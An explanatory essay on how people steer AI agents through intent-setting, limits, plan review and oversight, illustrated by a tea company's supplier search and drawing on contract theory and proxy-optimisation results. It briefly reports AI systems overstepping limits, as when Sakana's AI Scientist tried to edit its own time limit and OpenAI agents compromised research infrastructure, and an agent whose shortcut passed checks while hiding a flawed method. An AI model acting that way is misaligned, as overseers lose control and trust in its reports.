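# Human steering of AI agent systems: how much intent-setting and oversight keeps their work on mission

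## AI agents, missions and the gap between a request and its result

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by acting through tools such as a browser, a code editor or a company's databases. It takes a goal in plain language, plans the steps, carries them out, adjusts to the results and stops when it has something to return, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Programmers took up agents first, and people in other fields now use them for literature reviews and data analysis. An agent system consists of one or more agents, their tools, permissions and memory, and the checks on them.

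People steer an AI agent system by setting a direction, learning what the agents did, and then confirming or changing the direction. (Machine-learning researchers also use "steering" for a separate technique that alters a model's internal activity.) Steering takes time, and people delegate to save time. If they explain and check everything, they might as well do the job themselves, but if they do neither, they get whatever the agent produces. The difficulty is deciding how much to explain beforehand and how much to check during and after the work.

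The amount of work AI agents do has grown quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the newest models finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is how long the task takes a human, and METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns against reading it as the time an agent can act alone. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks,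 up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

### What an agent does with a goal

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, describes what happens between the request and the result. The model first interprets the goal and its context, then breaks the goal into a plan. A layer of software that connects the model to files, code, websites and outside services carries out the steps. The user then receives an output, and the system keeps a record of what it did, called a trace. Agents rarely move straight through this sequence, because they hit errors, find gaps in their information and revise the plan as they go.

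Even a trivial question can set off a lot of activity. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five agents in which one plans and coordinates while the others write code, run it, handle files and browse the web. Researchers asked it which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, in a log of 7,230 words, to produce an answer of two names.

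In those messages, the agents decided matters that the question had left open, such as which sources to consult. Passi and Singh call this the delegation of discretion, as distinct from the delegation of action. People have long delegated action. A driver, for example, relies partly on an airbag for protection, and the airbag does one thing under conditions that engineers fixed in advance. A person who gives an agent a goal also delegates the judgment about how to reach it.

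Judgment and labour are hard to separate, because what looks like labour often involves a good deal of judgment. Passi and Singh give the example of a scientific paper whose authors say that they "cleaned the data". Cleaning data means deciding which measurements count as errors and how much variation the final result can tolerate. A scientist who asks an agent to do the cleaning also hands over those decisions, even if nobody thought of them as decisions.

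### A request for a supplier

For example, the owner of a small tea company asks an agent to research cardboard box suppliers and recommend one. Her current supplier missed two deliveries before Christmas, and she wants a second supplier so that problems at one firm can't stop her shipments again.

That is her *intent*, which means what a person wants achieved and why, including what they would say if asked but have not written down. The unwritten part can be large. For instance, she would not want the agent to tell suppliers how badly she needs the boxes, and she would say so at once if asked, but the question has not come up.

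Her *mission* is what she intends the whole piece of work to achieve. Here it is to have a dependable second source of boxes in place before next winter. She can judge every intermediate result, such as a shortlist, a price table or a draft letter to a manufacturer, by whether it brings her closer to that goal.

The *specification* is the part of the intent that she writes down for the agent: goals, constraints, prohibitions, edge cases and tests of success. She asks the agent to compare at least five suppliers of food-safe boxes, find one that can deliver 10,000 a month at no more than 40 cents each, and recommend the cheapest that qualifies. She includes no prohibitions, and she leaves out the missed deliveries because she sees them as obvious background to the whole request.

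Any other decision that affects the result is an *open choice*, which the specification leaves to the agent. The owner has not said whether the price should include delivery, whether a trading firm that makes nothing itself counts as a supplier, or whether the agent may write to manufacturers in the company's name. The agent must settle at least some of these questions to finish, and the owner may never learn that they arose.

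The agent compares seven firms and recommends a trader who sells food-safe boxes at 36 cents and can deliver the volume. The recommendation meets every term she specified. But the trader buys from the same factory that makes her present supplier's boxes. The next breakdown there will cut off both suppliers, so she is as exposed as before.

Work is *on mission* when both its result and its method serve the intent behind the request, not just the words. The recommendation fails on the result. A different run might have failed on method if the agent had found an independent factory and got a good price by telling it that her current supplier had let her down and that she was in a hurry. She would have the result she wanted but would still object to how the agent got it.

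Experienced users expect such problems. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals who had adopted AI early to write two specifications for a long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. They explained the purpose to the colleague and left the method open, assuming that a person would infer what was unstated. They gave the AI detailed procedures with compulsory check-ins because they expected it to follow instructions literally and miss their intent. One participant assumed that an AI system would "just steamroll right ahead". The participants drew on past experience with agents and did not run the specifications, so the study is good evidence of what users believe about agents and weaker evidence of how agents behave.

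### The goal-plan-execution gap

Passi and Singh use the term *goal-plan-execution gap* for the difference between what a person asks an agent to do and what the agent does. A goal must become a plan, and the plan must become actions, and either step can go wrong while the other goes well. Their examples come from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team of biologists and computer scientists tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks.

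In one task, an agent had to compare fruit flies' movement with a small light on and with it off, using software estimates of each fly's forward speed in every video frame. The scientists expected it to average the speeds for each fly and then across the group. Instead, the agent took a single fly whose track had many labels and used its data for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the final numbers fell within the permitted tolerance, and the team at first counted the run as a success. The lead researcher later called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

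On one reading, this is a failure in the first translation, because the goal was about a group and the agent settled on a procedure about one fly. Passi and Singh place the lapse in execution, since the agent skipped a step of the plan that the scientists had in mind. The disagreement is small, but it is difficult to settle, because the plan to work per fly was obvious to the scientists and the output file could not show whether it was ever the agent's plan.

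A second task shows more clearly how execution can spoil a sound plan. The agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", with the leg on the ground, or "swing", with the leg in the air. A reasonable method is to convert the positions of the leg tip into speeds, smooth out the noise and label everything above a threshold as swing. The labels only make sense while the fly is walking, so the agent also had to align its results with a second file that marks the walking periods frame by frame. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for the difference, every label shifts by one frame, even though the code runs without an error and the graph still looks plausible.

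The tea company could suffer either kind of slip. An agent might plan the wrong task by turning "find a second source" into "rank sellers by price". It might also plan the right task but carry it out wrongly, for example by copying a price per hundred into a column of prices per box. A person who reads only the final recommendation has a fair chance of missing either slip.

Passi and Singh expect better agents to make such failures rarer but not to eliminate them. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people stop checking its work. Their evidence for the gap between request and result is a handful of closely observed cases, mostly from one laboratory. These cases show convincingly how output that looks sound can hide a bad procedure, but they don't establish how often this happens.

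### Three failures that look alike

People often step in while agents are working. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report involved at least one human intervention. Whether an intervention helps depends on why the agent was going wrong, which is seldom clear from a bad result. The agent behind the tea company's useless recommendation could have been unable to do the job, misread it, or understood it and done something else.

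The first possible explanation is inability. Perhaps the agent could not find out who makes a trader's boxes, or had the documents but could not draw the right conclusion from them. Current models still fall short on much professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, although two of them lead its index of model capabilities. METR had models design new evaluations, and the researchers who scored them considered none useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

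Clearer instructions do not give an agent an ability it lacks, but its owner can work around the gap. If the agent lacks access to trade records, she can grant it. If it lacks judgment, she can split the task into smaller steps or supply part of the solution herself. Passi and Singh count both among the ordinary ways of guiding an agent. But she is then doing some of the work she meant to delegate, and at some point delegating is no longer worth the trouble.

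Misreading a request is a different fault from inability, and it can persist in very able models. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model in METR's earlier evaluations. It also occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions, and in a separate, more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. Those poor choices fall somewhere between misreading and inability, since choosing a good measure takes both an understanding of the purpose and some skill. In the supplier case, the agent might have been able to trace the boxes to their factory but taken "supplier" to mean anyone who sells them.

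Better steering repairs this failure more directly than any other. It would probably have been enough for the owner to add a sentence saying that she wants protection against a breakdown at her current source, for the agent to ask a question, or for her to glance at its plan before it began. The misunderstanding is easy to fix once she knows what it is, but finding it can take a lot of work, because instructions are always incomplete and she cannot tell in advance which omission will matter.

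Suppose her specification had said outright that the boxes must come from a different factory, and the agent had recorded this in its notes but still recommended the trader because the trader was cheapest. Repeating the requirement would be unlikely to help much. Passi and Singh recount a similar documented case. In 2024 the company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, a system for automating research from the first idea to the written paper. Its developers had limited how long an experiment could take. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it, though it should have tried to make the experiments faster.

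The time limit was explicit, and the system found it and tried to change it. This was arguably still a misreading, since a time limit inside a program may look like any other line that a programmer is free to revise. Explicitly forbidding the change would help to show whether it was. If the behaviour stops once the instructions forbid it, the original wording was the problem; otherwise, the person needs some means of control other than instructions.

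People can also limit what an agent can reach and check its work without relying on its own account. Sakana's developers could place the time limit where the system has no permission to edit it. OpenAI took similar measures on a much larger scale in July 2026, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service in which its models trained, restored it under tighter restrictions and extended its monitoring. Such restrictions contain the damage but don't show whether the agent would behave the same way again if it had the chance. For the tea company, a more modest precaution is to let the agent draft an order but allow only the owner to place it.

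## The human-led steering loop, stage by stage

If only the owner can place an order, the tea company is protected from one kind of bad action, but she still doesn't know whether the search for a second box supplier matches what she wanted. She has to check the work against her intent and correct it if necessary, probably more than once. This cycle, which starts when she sets the intent, is the *steering loop*.

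The loop is *human-led* if the person decides what counts as success and can change that decision later. It is *strategic* if the person controls the aims and priorities but leaves most individual actions to the agents. "Human-led strategic steering loop" is a description, not an established term. Writers divide the cycle differently and use different names for its parts.

### Seven stages

The full loop has seven stages, although a small job can pass through several of them in one sentence or one glance.

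The owner begins by *setting the intent*, giving the agent her purpose along with the specification. If she leaves the purpose out, the agent has to guess it from her wording, and she may later judge the result by that wording too. The first version can be rough, since people often start a project without a clear picture of what they want, as one participant in the study by Petridis and colleagues remarked.

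*Setting limits and permissions* also runs from the person to the agents, but mostly through settings rather than written instructions. Passi and Singh describe limits such as restricting which folders and outside services an agent can reach, capping its computing time, and requiring confirmation before consequential actions. The owner might let the agent search the web and read her purchase records but keep it out of the company's email account. Without limits, a misreading can do as much damage as the agent's access allows. For example, an agent that takes "find a supplier" to include opening negotiations could write to seven manufacturers in a single morning.

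Next, the person *reviews the plan* that the agents send back. A misunderstanding is easiest to correct at this stage, because the agents have not yet built anything on it. A plan to rank sellers by unit price would show the owner that the agent had misunderstood the goal. But a plan covers only what the agents foresee, so Petridis and colleagues propose a test run in which the system does the whole job in miniature, such as a literature review with only a few papers. The person could then see that the system has no access to an important library, or that it skips a step. The researchers have not yet built or tested this.

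While the person *lets the agents work*, she and the agents communicate little. The agents settle the open choices, and she returns only for a question or a warning. Some people skip this stage because they can't leave the agents alone. They approve or redo each step, so the work moves only as fast as they can read.

When the agents stop, the person *receives an account*. A useful account contains the result, the sources, the choices the agents made and whatever they could not establish. If it contains only the result, the person cannot see faults in the method. For example, the owner sees food-safe boxes at 36 cents but cannot tell that the agent never asked who makes them. An account can also mislead, especially when an automated system condenses it.

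The person then *judges the account against the intent*. This stage is easy to skip without noticing because the person and the system exchange nothing during it. Comparing the recommendation with the specification is a different check, though it feels the same. The trader passes that check and fails only when the owner asks whether she would still get boxes if her current supplier's factory broke down.

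Finally she *redirects or stops* the work. If she does neither, her judgment has no effect. She can return to any earlier stage to add a requirement, grant access to trade records or reconsider the intent itself. If the agent finds that a single factory makes nearly all the boxes of her size, she might decide to rent storage and hold three months' stock instead. The agent would have done nothing wrong; she would have learned from its work that a second supplier was a poor way to get the protection she wanted.

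### Who is leading?

A person asked to approve every agent action leads the work only if she reads each request, understands it and sometimes refuses. Even then, she governs the work one action at a time, so the loop is not strategic. She can also lose sight of the aim, because fifty acceptable steps can add up to a recommendation she doesn't want. If she clicks "allow" out of habit, the agents decide the direction of the work, even though she formally approves each step. The approval screen looks the same in both cases, and only experiments can establish how much people catch at such prompts.

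Some people set an agent's goal once and never revisit it. For a short job, they only need to read the result and accept it to complete the loop. Ongoing jobs are harder because the goal can become outdated. For example, an agent might reorder cardboard boxes every month under a rule the owner wrote in March. If the company has switched to tins by October, the agent may still be buying cardboard because nothing has prompted the owner to change the rule.

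In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026), writing from the US National Defense University about military AI, draw this line more generously. They define meaningful human involvement as the sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces, either "at the point of decision or through upstream design authority". Under the last clause, someone who designed the limits well and then left might still count as involved. They include this clause because, at the highest of their five levels of autonomy, nobody deliberates at the moment of action, so people must exercise their judgment beforehand through design, testing and doctrine. But limits fixed in advance reflect what people intended when they set them. Relying on such limits is acceptable where the aim is stable and speed matters. It suits a tea company less well, and it arguably conflicts with the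 word "sustained" in their own definition.

The hardest case is when agents draft a person's aims. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026), a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a version that software teams may soon encounter. Agents can review their own results and recommend improvements to the *harness*, Morris's term for the specifications, quality checks and workflow guidance that control their work. At first, people consider each recommendation. Later, they might let some take effect automatically, based on scores for risk, cost and benefit.

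A person can still lead such a system while the agents change only how they do the work. But the harness also contains the specifications and tests, so agents with permission to improve it could change how success is measured. The loop is no longer human-led if they can do that without a person deciding on the change.

People often adopt aims that others have drafted, and the participants in the study by Petridis and colleagues wanted an AI that would help them write their specifications. Whoever drafts the aim, the person needs to be able to explain why it is worth pursuing and to notice when a draft has it wrong. One difficulty, Annett and Giordano warn, is that a machine that selects the options can narrow the decision before any human review begins. As a modest precaution, the owner can write down her purpose in a sentence before she reads the agent's version.

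### What a person needs in order to steer

Authority to change direction is worth little to someone who cannot tell that a change is due. Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- *Knowledge* is a realistic understanding of what the agents can do and how they tend to fail.
- *Observation* means seeing and being able to interpret the agents' steps and assumptions as well as their output.
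- *Control* is the power to direct the work, for instance by restricting tools or forbidding a course of action.
- *Intervention* means pausing, redirecting, undoing or shutting down the work in time.

Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button only helps a person who knows when to press it. Yet in the systems observed, builders concentrated on intervention and, to some extent, control. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

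Passi and Singh also divide oversight into three practices. In *post-hoc auditing*, people review the output and records after a run. In *real-time monitoring*, they watch the run and intervene during it. Passi and Singh use *steering* only for the configuration and guidance that people give before a run starts. The steering loop includes all three practices.

Their fruit-fly case shows how much an audit depends on the auditor's knowledge. The agent used one fly's data for the whole group and still got acceptable numbers. The team runs agents on fixed tasks and examines the outputs and logs afterwards, so it could catch the fault only after the run. The researchers caught it because they checked how the agent had produced the numbers and knew the laboratory's rule of computing per fly and then averaging. A reader without that training could have seen the same records and thought that using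 one typical fly was a sensible shortcut.

It is reasonable to fail this run because its numbers were right only by luck, and the same procedure could give a wrong answer on another group. The procedure also discards the variation between flies, which the scientists need to interpret the difference between light and dark.

The team could have made the audit much easier by asking, before the run, for a table with one row per fly. The agent would then have had to do the missing step, leave the rows out, or fill them with copies of one animal's data, and the last two are easy to spot.

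Monitoring can rely on similarly simple signs. In the leg-movement task, the lead researcher plots the positions of the left and right front legs as two coloured lines. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, he can tell that something has gone wrong without reading any code. The plot won't reveal an error that shifts every label by one frame, because the lines still alternate. Passi and Singh nevertheless prefer selected cues of this kind to complete logs, because a person can act on them while the agent is still working. The tea company's equivalent might be a column in the price table for the factory behind each seller. A blank there, or the name of the factory the company already depends on, would stand out.

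### In the loop, on the loop and the "why" loop

Policy documents usually use other terms for these matters. In April 2019, the European Union published ethics guidelines that called for oversight by a human in the loop, on the loop or in command, according to AIwire's *EU Promotes ‘Human-Centric’ AI* (2019). *Human oversight*, a datacraft guide that draws on the EU's, defines the three terms. A human *in the loop* intervenes in every decision the system makes. A human *on the loop* intervenes during the system's design and then monitors it in operation. A human *in command* oversees the system and its wider implications and decides when and how to use it.

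Software developers have started to use the same words differently. For Morris, a developer in the loop inspects the code that agents write, and a developer on the loop builds and maintains the harness. When an agent produces something bad, the developer in the loop corrects it, whereas the one on the loop changes the harness so that later work comes out right. A manager who watches a dashboard with a stop button is therefore on the loop in the European sense but not in Morris's.

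Both pairs of terms describe where the person is in the process, but not who chose the aim. A person in the loop can decide every loan application under criteria she isn't allowed to question. "In command" is closer to human-led steering, but it concerns the use of a system as a whole, while a steering loop concerns the aim of a particular piece of work.

Morris also separates a "why" loop from a "how" loop. In the why loop, people turn an idea into working software, see what it does and revise the idea. The how loop produces the code, tests and other intermediate products needed to do that. Strategic steering happens mostly in the why loop, but some of it has to happen in the how loop. For example, the tea company's owner also cares what manufacturers hear about her business, which is part of the how. Morris wants people to shape the how loop too, but for efficiency, because agents work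 faster and go off track less often in well-structured code.

In *Own the Outer Loop*, Osmani (2026) describes an inner loop in which agents investigate, build and verify, and an outer loop in which an engineer reviews the evidence they produce. The engineer decides whether to ship, block or redirect the work, and must be able to explain that decision afterwards. This role is close to the last three stages of the steering loop, though Osmani emphasizes the decision to release the work more than what the engineer might learn from it about the aim.

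### Supervisory control and mission command

Engineers were studying such loops long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, with particular attention to *supervisory control*. In this arrangement, a person sets the conditions for a computer, monitors it and adjusts it from time to time, while the computer handles the moment-to-moment control. In one system of that period, an operator could teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt by recording a few positions and force limits. The computer then turned the nut, pulled, measured the resistance and repeated this until the nut came free.

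Sheridan later described the supervisor's work as planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the experience for the next plan. Those steps closely match the steering loop, but the choices left to the arm were far smaller than those left to an agent. The arm had to determine whether the nut was still on the bolt, while an agent looking for a supplier has to determine what a supplier is.

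Armies have more experience of delegating that kind of judgment. In *mission command*, a commander states the purpose and the desired result and leaves the means to subordinates. The U.S. Army's 2019 doctrine on the subject, *ADP 6-0*, traces the method to Prussian reforms after a defeat by Napoleon. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought no plan could be certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Officers on the spot often knew more than headquarters, so he wanted orders to give the objective and leave out tactical details.

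In the doctrine's example, Ulysses Grant set the intent and reviewed the plan, but let William Sherman decide how to carry it out. Grant wrote to Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War, asking him to break up the opposing army under Joseph Johnston and damage the enemy's war resources. He left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way", but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman replied within days. He promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies, which showed Grant that he understood how his part served the whole campaign.

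Other parts of the doctrine also apply to steering agents. A commander's intent describes what counts as success and should rarely exceed a short paragraph. The British field marshal William Slim let his staff write his orders but always drafted the intention himself. That is a sensible rule for anyone whose agents offer to draft the aims. Commanders still supervise after giving the order. According to the U.S. Army, the level of supervision should depend on factors such as risk, training, trust and shared understanding, and it can change from one phase of an operation to the next.

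Agents differ from officers in how much background they share with the person giving the orders. Officers share schooling, doctrine and a professional language, and many have trained together, so an order can omit what everyone already knows. An agent new to the tea company has no information about the missed deliveries before Christmas. The owner can narrow this gap by giving it documents and a lasting memory of earlier work.

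She can't hold agents accountable the way an army commander holds subordinates accountable. Commanders remain fully responsible for what their subordinates do, but the subordinates must also answer to them for how they use their authority. An officer who abuses it can lose a command or a career. Agents, as Osmani points out, cannot bear the consequences of what they do, so only people can answer for it.

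Initiative is another difficulty, because mission command requires subordinates to depart from orders that no longer fit the situation. People may want some of that from an agent, but Sakana's system also departed from its orders when it tried to extend its own time limit. Even armies struggle with mission command. General Stephen Townsend admitted that many American soldiers found it "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis.

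### A compass for colleagues, railway tracks for AI

People who use agents regularly seem to notice the lack of shared context, and they compensate by writing more. In a study by Petridis and colleagues, 16 professionals from one institution each imagined managing a new team member and chose a complex project that would take a few months. They spent 20 minutes writing a specification for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI system, and the researchers varied which came first. The specifications for AI averaged 346 words and those for people averaged 175, though lengths varied a lot between participants.

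The researchers compare instructions written for a person to a compass and instructions written for an AI to railway tracks. All 16 participants specified what the AI had to produce, and half told it where to look for information. One participant, who was planning a home renovation, listed city departments, neighbourhood records and social media posts for the AI to consult. He said he would keep only the first two paragraphs for a person, because he would only hire someone who already knew where to look.

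The specifications written for humans and for AI differed less than the metaphor suggests. Both explained the project's motivation and goals, and at least one participant gave the AI everything in the human version and then added more. Participants were willing to tell an AI their purpose but doubted that this would be enough. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple.

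Much of the extra text set out a steering loop. One participant demanded a daily report on what the AI had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do next and whether its thinking had changed. Another told it to wait for her approval of the search criteria before starting a literature search. But participants disliked having to arrange this in advance. One compared it to sending commands to a Mars rover and waiting 18 minutes to learn whether he had pushed the wrong button. Ideally, the AI would question the goal before starting and then stay in close contact, without needing the encouragement they would give a colleague.

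These are the habits of a small group at a large technology company where, as Petridis and colleagues note, staff rarely see what the computing costs. The participants also had the models of 2025 in mind, and newer ones may need less detailed instructions. But better models won't change the fact that people write a detailed script before the work begins, when they know least about what it will involve. If the tea company's owner had listed five websites to search and ten columns to fill in, her request would have been several times longer and would still have left out the factory, because she hadn't thought of it.

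## Why instructions are incomplete and how much must be said

People who build machines have long worried that their instructions leave something important out. By 1960, checkers programs that learned from their games could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) saw a danger in such machines even if they never became cleverer than people, because a fast machine can finish a job before anyone understands how it works. He warned that if we can't interfere once the machine has started, we need to make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we actually want.

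The condition in that warning is easy to overlook. Wiener imagines a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt, surrounded by bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped the machines on any day, but he didn't know he needed to. A person can therefore protect herself by getting the purpose right at the start or by staying able to correct it in time. Lawyers and economists have spent decades on the first approach, because the same difficulty arises whenever one person hires another.

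### Why contracts have gaps

Ideally, an employer and a worker would sign a complete contract, which fixes what the worker receives for every action in every situation that could arise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that such contracts are routinely impossible and that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. Applied to an agent, the argument has five premises:

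1. The agent has to make choices that affect the result, and what it meets along the way determines which choices come up.
2. The person can't foresee everything the agent will meet.
3. Some of what she does foresee, she can't describe clearly enough for the agent to apply, or can't check afterwards.
4. Writing down the rest takes time, and at some point another clause costs more than the mistake it would prevent.
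5. Some choices depend on information that nobody has yet.

The agent will therefore have to settle some choices itself. This conclusion doesn't need all five premises. Even someone with perfect foresight would eventually stop writing because of the fourth, and someone with unlimited patience would still leave gaps because of the second. The fifth can even make a gap desirable. Economists describe contracts that the parties deliberately leave incomplete because they expect to renegotiate when they know more.

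Even a short agreement that looks complete has gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

The argument is weakest for closed tasks. In noughts and crosses, a player can consider every possible position, so someone could write instructions that cover them all. The same is true of sorting a table by price. But people mostly want agents for open-ended work. For language models, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise concludes that there are too many possible outputs for anyone to define the right response in every case.

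People manage with incomplete contracts because shared norms, backed by courts, supply the terms that a contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. It learned the job in an empty room, and now a vase stands in its path. Its reward doesn't account for vases, so it knocks the vase over. A worker paid per box would walk around it. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed.

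A fixed rule against breaking things would be a poor substitute. If the boxes hold equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred, in which case the patients themselves may care a great deal. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore called for research on AI that can predict what a particular community would condemn, whatever its norms. Today's language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about law, manners and blame, and most could explain why people walk around a vase.

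Norms can fill only the gaps that are much the same for everyone. The tea company's agent can infer from them that it shouldn't threaten a supplier or invent a quotation, but it can't learn about the two missed deliveries before Christmas that way. A court couldn't have read those deliveries into the owner's request either.

Adding terms can also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that rewarding the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. The owner's request has a similar imbalance. She named a price to the cent but didn't mention dependability, so a diligent agent will work hard on the price.

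### What happens to the things nobody names

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this imbalance mathematically. A person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Her utility, U, measures how good she finds the world as a whole. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. A robot changes the world on her behalf, but she can name only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot therefore maximizes a *proxy*, a score that depends only on the J named attributes.

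The paper's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, so utility is the sum of the four values. The squares of the values can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The proxy includes revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement, which is harder. It leaves out diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement, and well-being, which is much harder.

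Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the designer benefits at first, and the total rises to 20 when all four values reach 5. But the score can still rise, so the system keeps shifting attention the same way. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

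As long as an unnamed attribute is above its lowest possible value, the robot can reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a named attribute, and improve its score. So the robot can't finish until every unnamed attribute is at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this as their first theorem, for any case in which the robot's changes eventually settle. The result need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable.

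Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that any state of the world far enough from the current one is either unattainable or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of attainable states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded.) Roughly, this holds when each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses as it grows. The second condition is that at least one unnamed attribute can fall far enough. Given the first condition, for any level of utility, however low, there is a depth such that if the unnamed attribute can fall that far, fully optimising the proxy leaves the person at or below that level. This holds for every fixed proxy of this kind and every method of optimising it, so a more capable robot doesn't help. Where the first condition fails, some incomplete proxies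 avoid unlimited loss.

One remedy is for the robot to improve the named attributes while holding every unnamed one at its present value. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the score is then a real gain for the person. This is difficult because the robot must avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it. Permissions are a crude version of this remedy for AI agents. For example, an agent without access to the company's email can't damage the company's relations with suppliers by writing to them.

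The other remedy is to update the proxy repeatedly. The person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. Updating alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the robot ruins an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain before her first check. Her safest choice would then be never to start it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it doesn't waste resources and gives up an unnamed attribute only to benefit a named one. They also assume that it changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks.

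Under these assumptions, she can name the J attributes that matter most to her at the moment, let the robot work for one interval and then choose again. Each interval leaves her better off, until her top J + 1 attributes all matter equally. She never has to write down everything she values, but she must know what matters most now, and the robot must let her change its instructions or switch it off. Combining both remedies would lead to the best attainable state, though each is hard to put into practice.

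The theorem applies less clearly to present-day agents. The robot in the model has "no inherent connection" to what the person values, which is true of an algorithm that counts clicks but not of an agent built on a language model, which starts with a good deal of knowledge about what people want and would object to. The tea company's agent also optimises very little. It compares seven firms and stops, whereas the theorem concerns what happens when optimisation continues to its limit, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that a request for cheap boxes will end in ruin.

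Later mathematical work supports this only in part. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a proxy can be catastrophic to optimise however small its error. But the catastrophic proxy in the proof is contrived, and the paper predicts that most natural proxies will be well aligned if they have to meet strong conditions.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more natural mistake. In its example, a robot should reach a goal by way of a useful intermediate step. The proxy reward gives full credit for reaching the goal and one-twentieth as much for each moment spent at the intermediate step. After reaching the goal, the robot has to wait a very long time before it can try again, so it earns more on average by staying at the intermediate step forever. A designer could easily make this mistake, for instance by giving a sales agent a little credit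 for every quotation it collects.

An agent can also know what people value without acting on it. Sakana's system had an explicit time limit and tried to extend it. Knowing human values makes the worst case less likely, but it does not prove that training rewarded the agent for using that knowledge.

A weaker version of the theorem still holds for everyday steering. An attribute is at risk if the person doesn't name it, the agent doesn't guess it, and it conflicts with something she did name. An independent factory may well charge more than a trader, so the owner's instruction to recommend the cheapest qualifying supplier worked against the independence she wanted. She could have reduced this conflict by accepting any supplier below 40 cents.

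### How many choices can stay open?

If agents can guess much of what people want, the length of a specification should depend on how well they guess. Suppose a job contains 20 choices that the instructions leave open, and the agent has a 95% chance of settling each one as the person would wish, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 99% per choice, the chance is 82%.

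The person can also start from the reliability she needs. The last column of the table gives the largest number of choices she can leave open and still have a 90% chance that the agent gets them all right.

| Chance of guessing one choice correctly | Chance that all 20 are right | Choices that can stay open for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 1 |
| 95% | 36% | 2 |
| 99% | 82% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 105 |

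With an agent that is right 95% of the time, she would have to settle 18 of the 20 choices herself, compared with 10 at 99% and none at 99.5%. These figures are illustrative, not experimental results, but they show why a small improvement in guessing can save a lot of writing, and why an agent that seems reliable on any single point can still disappoint on a long job.

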